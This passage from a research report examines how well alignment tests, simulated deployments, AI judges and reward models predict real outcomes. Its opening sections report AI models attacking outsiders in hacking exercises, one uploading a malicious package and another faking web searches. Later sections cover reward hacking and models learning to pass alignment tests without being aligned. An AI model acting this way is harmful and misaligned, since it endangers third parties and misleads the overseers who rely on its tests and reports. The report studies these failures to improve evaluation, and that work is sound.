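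Anthropic found a similar pattern in a separate incident. During a test that a contractor had accidentally connected to the internet, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Other copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Clearer evidence largely didn't change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic first said that the model appeared to have attacked because it believed the target was simulated, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

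Evaluators can't dismiss misbehavior in a test just because the model said the scenario was fake, since models sometimes say the same in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that one of its models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

But the replay doesn't measure the gap between test and deployment, because every run was itself a simulation and Mythos 5 may not have believed some of the edits. The runs also began when the model was about to attack, so they show how rarely it stopped at that point but not how often it would get there. Not all models respond alike. In another incident that Anthropic examined, Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real, but did so much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

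### Suspecting a simulation and suspecting an alignment test

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises to see whether the July behavior was an isolated case. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts at the assigned target, and the researchers recorded whether the model then attacked an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated | Main reason given for not attacking |
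|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Harmful or out of scope |
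| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

The two kinds of suspicion can bias these rates in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no one to get hurt, which would make the test rate too high. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret for this reason, although its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. A model that thinks someone is testing its alignment may hold back, which would make the rate too low.

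Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and identified the test's purpose in 45% when asked afterward. The Anthropic models released after it did so much more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the fall in attack rate from 60% to nearly zero reflects better alignment rather than better recognition of the test. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is also less reassuring than Opus 5.5's in one respect, because GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles that a more capable model might get past.

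The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's own simulated version of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, compared with 1% or less in AISI's exercises. The two organizations counted somewhat different actions, but a developer trying to estimate the rate in deployment would have no basis for choosing between 30% and 1%. Both tests do support the conclusion that Mythos 5 was the worst of the three. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed a problem this severe, and the company says it is an open research problem to build alignment tests that represent deployment.

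### Forecasts from real conversations

Building a test from real use can make it representative and harder for the model to recognize. In what Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, a developer takes a random sample of conversations with its current model and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. Automated graders measure how often these replies contain each kind of misbehavior, and those rates are the forecast for deployment. After release, the same graders assess the new model's real conversations so the developer can compare the forecast with what happened.

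Most safety tests lack a comparison with behavior in deployment. Williams and colleagues made one for several models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated the method after the model's release. They analyzed the earlier models in retrospect.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates would probably correlate well too, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. When the researchers compared deployment simulation with that simpler forecast for GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was closer to the actual rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but was not better overall.

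Developers mostly need to know what a new version will change, and deployment simulation did better at predicting this. Among misbehaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which covers only disallowed content, uses difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. On the changes that both methods could predict, deployment simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, which is close to chance. Of the chatbot safety tests in these comparisons, deployment simulation comes closest to trial-level surrogacy, with each release treated as an intervention. However, the evidence comes from only a few releases of closely related models from one company.

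The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies within its own real conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same as in deployment, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment turned out to cause most of the large errors, and without its contribution the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect a mismatch in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed, but they haven't yet reported a new forecast to confirm the improvement.

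The simulated conversations also resembled real ones much more closely on measures of the model's awareness. On all three measures, GPT-5.2's rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic, whereas the rates in ordinary alignment tests were often off by a factor of hundreds.

Outside researchers don't have a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts correctly predicted which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time. That is enough for a rough outside check on a company's claims, at least for ChatGPT, the source of WildChat's conversations.

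### Agents and rare failures

Most of these results concern a single reply in a chat. An agent may issue hundreds of commands that read and change files, and a developer can't test an unreleased model on live systems. OpenAI's researchers had another model simulate the responses to those commands, using about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's employees. When the simulator had no extra information, a GPT-5.4 judge comparing a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past responses and read-only network services. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the sessions apart.

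A stronger model might still notice that it is in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra usually did in AISI's exercises, though those scenarios were invented rather than reconstructed from real work. A simulation that passes with one generation of models therefore needs to be checked again with the next.

Rare failures are a harder problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing even one case, and a developer would need about 30 million for a 95% chance. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this in the estimate. That would help only if some past conversation could already trigger the failure. If a new model has new capabilities, its users will make requests that no earlier conversation contains,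 and developers will still need to invent scenarios to test those.

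## AI judges and reward models in place of human outcomes

Deployment simulation uses the same automated graders for the forecast and the later check, so any misbehavior they overlook will be missing from both. An AI judge, a model that scores another model's output, is itself a surrogate, usually for a person's opinion or for what later happens to a user. Developers use AI scores both to choose between finished models and as a target in training, and a score can be good enough for the first use but not the second.

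### Four kinds of validity

Schultzberg describes four things people can mean when they call a test of an AI product valid. The table applies each meaning to a customer support chatbot.

| Level | What researchers compare | Evidence that the test is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Verdicts on single replies | The AI judge and people mark the same replies as correct |
| System | Different models | The models that score higher are the ones people prefer |
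| User | Surrogate and outcome for the same customer | A new version affects the outcome only through the surrogate |
| Intervention | Effects of many past changes | Changes that raised the score also solved more customers' problems |

A company deciding whether to release a change needs the last kind, which is trial-level surrogacy. The third kind is Prentice's condition, and Schultzberg proves that it can hold perfectly while the last fails completely. Suppose a company has made four changes to its chatbot. Two raised the surrogate by 1 point and two by 2 points. In every case the outcome depended only on the surrogate, but the strength of the link differed:

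| Change | Effect on surrogate | Outcome per point of surrogate | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Prentice's condition holds within each change, yet knowing how much a change raised the surrogate gives no clue about whether it helped.

### A rule for releasing, rejecting or testing a change

Schultzberg turns a record of past changes into a rule for new ones. The company estimates the probability that a change will bring no benefit or do harm, given its effect on the offline test. If that probability is at most 10%, the company releases the change without an A/B test. If the probability of a benefit is at most 10%, it rejects the change. Otherwise, it runs the A/B test.

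In the paper's main example, past changes to a support chatbot raised its test score by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. They raised the share of problems solved by 0.05 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The trial-level R-squared is 0.6, and the test measures each change's effect with a standard error of 1 point. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the best prediction for a new change is

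predicted effect on problems solved = 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured effect on score − 0.5)

and the true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. A measured gain of 2.94 points gives a prediction of 0.28, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so there is a 10% chance that the change does not help. This gain is the surrogate threshold effect. The company can release changes that gain at least 2.94 points and reject those that lose at least 3.02.

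With these thresholds, the company can decide on only 20% of changes from the offline test alone, releasing 14% and rejecting 6%. The other 80% still need an A/B test, although an R-squared of 0.6 would be respectable for a medical surrogate. With an R-squared of 0.3, the company could release fewer than 3% of its changes this way.

The calculation also assumes that the company knows the true relationship, but the company has to estimate it. In simulations with 200 past changes and a stricter limit of 5%, the estimated rule exceeded its limit 13% of the time. Few companies have 200 comparable changes to learn from.

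### Noise and the choice of past changes

A company that simply correlated its past results would probably underestimate its test. In the chatbot example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the observed variance is real. For the share of problems solved, the true variance is 0.09 and measurement error adds another 0.09, so only half is real. The observed R-squared is therefore

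0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A company that saw 0.24 might abandon a useful test. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement error from each variance before calculating R-squared.

The correction can also make a test look better than it is. It assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the outcome, which may be false if the company calculates both from the same conversations. In a simulation where the two kinds of error had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected R-squared averaged 0.98 instead of 0.6. The rule then released too many changes, and 11.6% of those released brought no benefit or did harm, above the 10% limit.

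Mixing different kinds of change can also make R-squared misleadingly high. Schultzberg describes two groups of changes, within each of which the score does not predict the outcome. One group has low average effects on both score and outcome, and the other has high average effects on both. Pooling them gives an R-squared of 0.81, because the score distinguishes one group from the other. A company might get this result by combining small edits to a chatbot's instructions with replacements of the whole model. The score would correctly show that new models tend to be better, but it would not help the company decide which edit to release.

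### A judge that treats two versions differently

Random error shrinks as the company adds test questions, but an AI judge can also be biased. A judge that makes the same mistakes on both versions of a chatbot does little damage, because it shrinks every effect by the same proportion. The problem is a judge that is harsher on one version, as in this example from Schultzberg:

| | Old version | New version |
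|---|---|---|
| Replies that are correct | 63% | 65% |
| Correct replies that the judge passes | 90% | 87% |
| Incorrect replies that the judge passes | 5% | 5% |
| All replies that the judge passes | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The new version is 2 points better, but the judge scores it 0.25 points worse. More test questions would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. This bias can easily arise because AI judges tend to favor text like their own, so a change in a chatbot's style may change its score without changing its quality.

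Having people check samples of replies from both versions would reveal the bias. If the company knew only that the judge's accuracy differed by at most 3 points between versions, a measured loss of 0.25 points could mean anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2. A judge can therefore agree with people on the great majority of replies without its scores showing which of two similar versions is better.

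### Headlines on Upworthy

Schultzberg tried the rule on real data from Upworthy, a news site that ran thousands of randomized tests of its headlines. Each of the 183 changes replaced one headline with another for the same article. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

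After correction for noise, the R-squared was 0.023. Noise can't explain this result, since both effects were measured fairly precisely. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points to release a headline untested, but the scale allows a gain of at most 100, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test. This shows that the rule can detect a poor surrogate. The low R-squared is weak evidence against AI judges in general, because the judge rated clarity, and a headline that gives away the story may give readers less reason to click.

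Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a companion study that asked the same model to predict the click rate itself. The effect of changing a headline, as estimated from the raw predictions, was only 39% of the true effect. The researchers used past experiments to learn how predictions relate to clicks. Adjusting the predictions with a straight-line fit still missed the true effect by 3.8 standard errors, but two more flexible methods came within sampling error of it.

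Headlines are a favorable case because they are short and the archive contains thousands of similar experiments. A company that wants to test a new pricing model may have no comparable experiments. Spotify points out that AI predictions would save the most effort on such unfamiliar changes, where there is also the least reason to trust the predictions.

### Random audits after release

Replacing A/B tests with a surrogate also removes the evidence needed to check whether the surrogate still works. Once the company in the chatbot example adopts the rule, it runs A/B tests only on changes that score between −3.02 and +2.94. It releases changes that score higher without measuring the outcome, so it may not notice if large gains in the score stop helping customers. D'Agostino had the same worry about approving cancer drugs based on progression-free survival.

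Schultzberg simulated this failure, with the company considering 150 changes in each round. From the seventh round on, gains in the score beyond 2 points reduce the share of problems solved, as they might if employees had learned to write changes that the judge scores highly. Without audits, the company releases about 19 changes per round, and 31% of them are harmful or useless, three times the promised limit. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

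The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that qualify for release, even though they could be released without one. When the simulated company audited 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically within three or four rounds. The audits need not delay releases, because the company can release a change to most users and keep a small group on the old version for comparison. Confirmatory trials play a similar role for drugs with accelerated approval, although regulators require them for each drug instead of a random sample.

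Audits work only for outcomes that an A/B test can measure. They could show that a chatbot solves fewer problems, but they would probably miss a very rare catastrophic failure.

### Auditing the winners of a search

The risk grows when people use a surrogate to pick the best of many candidates, because the winner is often the one whose score is most inflated. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) call this inflation the "selection tax". If 100 designs are equally good and a model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top prediction will be about 2.5 points too high on average. With 1,000 designs, the average error rises to about 3.2 points.

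A highly accurate model can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose half of 1,000 designs have a value of 1 and the other half have a value of 0. A model predicts every value perfectly except for one design with a value of 0, which it rates at 1.1. Its R-squared is above 0.99, but the design it rates highest has no value.

Ma and Zhao tested this with models that predict how well machine-learning systems will perform after training. They knew the true result for every candidate, so they could see the consequences of each choice. Two models built by the same method could not be told apart by checking a random sample of candidates, because each overrated about a quarter of them by more than an acceptable margin. But when the models were used to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, one never overrated its choice and the other always did.

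They instead recommend auditing the candidates that the model scores highest. The auditor repeatedly draws a new set of candidates and measures the true value of the one with the top score. If 300 such audits find no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the model's selections fail. Across 432 prediction models, a version of this audit had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the loss from relying on the model's selections, while the correlation for R-squared was as low as 0.33. For an AI judge, this suggests having people check the replies it ranks highest, as well as the random sample that developers normally use.

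An audit applies to one trained model and one source of candidates, so it no longer holds when either changes. The model's own predictions can't serve as the new measurements needed to approve it again. In one search, a model trained only on poor designs predicted a score of 0.43 for the design it ranked highest, which actually scored 0.34. When Ma and Zhao required a real measurement before accepting any result, a biased model wasted some of the budget but could not produce a false conclusion of this kind.

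### Reward models and the gold-reward experiments

Training a language model on a score puts more pressure on that score than choosing between finished candidates. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and by the usual formula

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

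If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores. In a simpler alternative, called best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and developers keep the one with the highest score.

The ideal reference is human judgment of the new answers, but measuring it throughout training would require many human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers trained proxy reward models on its preferences, optimized language models against those proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

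Both scores rose at first. As the language model moved further from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score leveled off and then fell. This is overoptimization, a surrogate paradox that gets worse the harder developers optimize. Larger language models gained less from the optimization but showed about the same gap between the two scores. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point did not measurably improve the gold score it reached at a given distance.

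The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar decline in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also reports that retraining a reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far developers can safely push with a given amount of data. The gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

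√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized and original language models. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

If K is large enough not to limit the gain, increasing the number of comparisons M from 1,000 to a million doubles log M but raises the possible gain by only 41%. If M is fixed, letting K grow much beyond log M brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization, so a developer with little data should stop optimizing early.

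These experiments measure how far a proxy departs from a gold model, which is a surrogate for human judgment. If the gold model scores long answers or flattery higher than people would, a proxy that learns the same bias will appear accurate.

### Reward-model accuracy and the trained model's quality

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test questions on which it prefers the right answer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) checked in *RewardBench 2* whether accuracy predicts how useful a reward model will be. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. Accuracy on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

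Accuracy was a much poorer guide when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models for training. The least accurate ones produced worse language models, but those with scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy the method behind a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

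Part of the difference may come from how far each method can move a language model. Best-of-16 can only pick among answers the model already writes, and its divergence from the original model is at most about 1.8. Training can move the model much further, until it often writes answers that the original would almost never have written. A benchmark of ordinary answers contains few of these, so it can't show how the reward model will score them.

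*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. They were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, where Qwen3-14B scored 74.1, 87.9 and 65.2, and RRM-32B scored 74.7, 88.5 and 65.1. However, a language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though the reward it received rose steadily throughout.

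The difference seems to lie in the models' reasons for their choices. In one example, a user describes a disastrous presentation, and the better answer is the more sympathetic one. A reward model can choose that answer because it has bullet points. The choice counts as correct on a benchmark, but a language model trained on such choices may learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

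Lai and colleagues also tested whether making a reward model more accurate improves the language models trained with it. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model to choose the right answers raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the average score of the language models trained with it fell slightly, from 58.1 to 57.6. When they trained the reward model to give sound reasons as well, its accuracy was similar (89.8%) and the average score rose to 59.7.

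Across all the reward models compared in one study, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained language model. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 when a choice counted as correct only if the reward model's reason for it was also sound. This is promising, but it rests on a handful of reward models, several of which the researchers had trained by their own method. It also depends on another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, which supplied the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

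Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some do no harm and others even help. In their simplified model of training, the push toward an answer is

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a language model gives a bad answer 45% of the time, a mediocre one 50% and an excellent one 5%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.3. Training pushes the model toward each answer by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The push is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the mediocre answer and 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 for the excellent one, so the model may get stuck giving mediocre answers. If a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.05. The push toward the mediocre answer becomes −0.025, and the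 push toward the excellent one rises to 0.0475.

By the same formula, a wrong reward for an answer the model almost never gives has little effect, at least early in training. Shang and colleagues used these ideas to build versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predicted the trained model's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, also reports that its scores correlate better with results after training than those of other benchmarks. None of these papers offers a score that developers can rely on for every combination of reward model and language model.

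### Selecting with a test and training against it

The same difference between choosing and training matters for tests of alignment. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of the resulting models are aligned. A test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of these pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of these also pass. If the developer uses the test only to choose among models, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

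Now suppose the developer rewards models for passing the test during training. If a small adjustment is enough to make a misaligned model pass, training will probably produce that adjustment, since it is easier than changing the model's goals. All 1,000 models then pass, but each still has a 10% chance of being aligned, so the test no longer helps the developer tell which ones are.

In general,

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

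Training on the test tends to push the last ratio toward 1. It can still be worthwhile if it makes enough models aligned, as these invented cases show:

| Use of the test | Models that are aligned | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance of alignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Training teaches only how to pass | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
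| Training also aligns some models | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Training aligns most models | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Training aligns some, and the test still catches others | 40% | 95% | 50% | 56% |

Training on a test is most likely to help early, when a model may not yet be capable of faking a pass and its values may still be easy to shape. If those values persist as the model becomes more capable, the developer benefits even though the test can no longer detect misalignment. Training is also more likely to help if the test is hard to pass without the property the developer wants. A test of whether a model admits its mistakes would be a bad target, because the model could pass by hiding them.

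The choice also depends on how many models the developer can afford to discard. With selection only, 18% of candidates pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one. A developer that can pay for only one full-size run has an 82% chance of getting a model that fails, and such a model has only about a 1% chance of being aligned. If the developer would release a failing model anyway, raising the share of aligned models from 10% to 30% helps it more than keeping the test informative.

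The 50% figure for selection assumes that the candidates succeed or fail independently, but ideas from the same laboratory may share a flaw. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of the candidates are aligned and a 90% chance that none are. If the first candidate then fails and the second passes, the results cancel out and the chance of alignment returns to 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%.

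A developer who adjusts the training method after each failure and tries again is also slowly training against the test. This usually puts much less pressure on the model than rewarding it for passing at every training step, but the pressure grows with the number of attempts. Keeping a second test in reserve helps only if learning to pass the first doesn't also teach the model to pass the second. For example, two tests that check for the same suspicious phrases would probably both fail.
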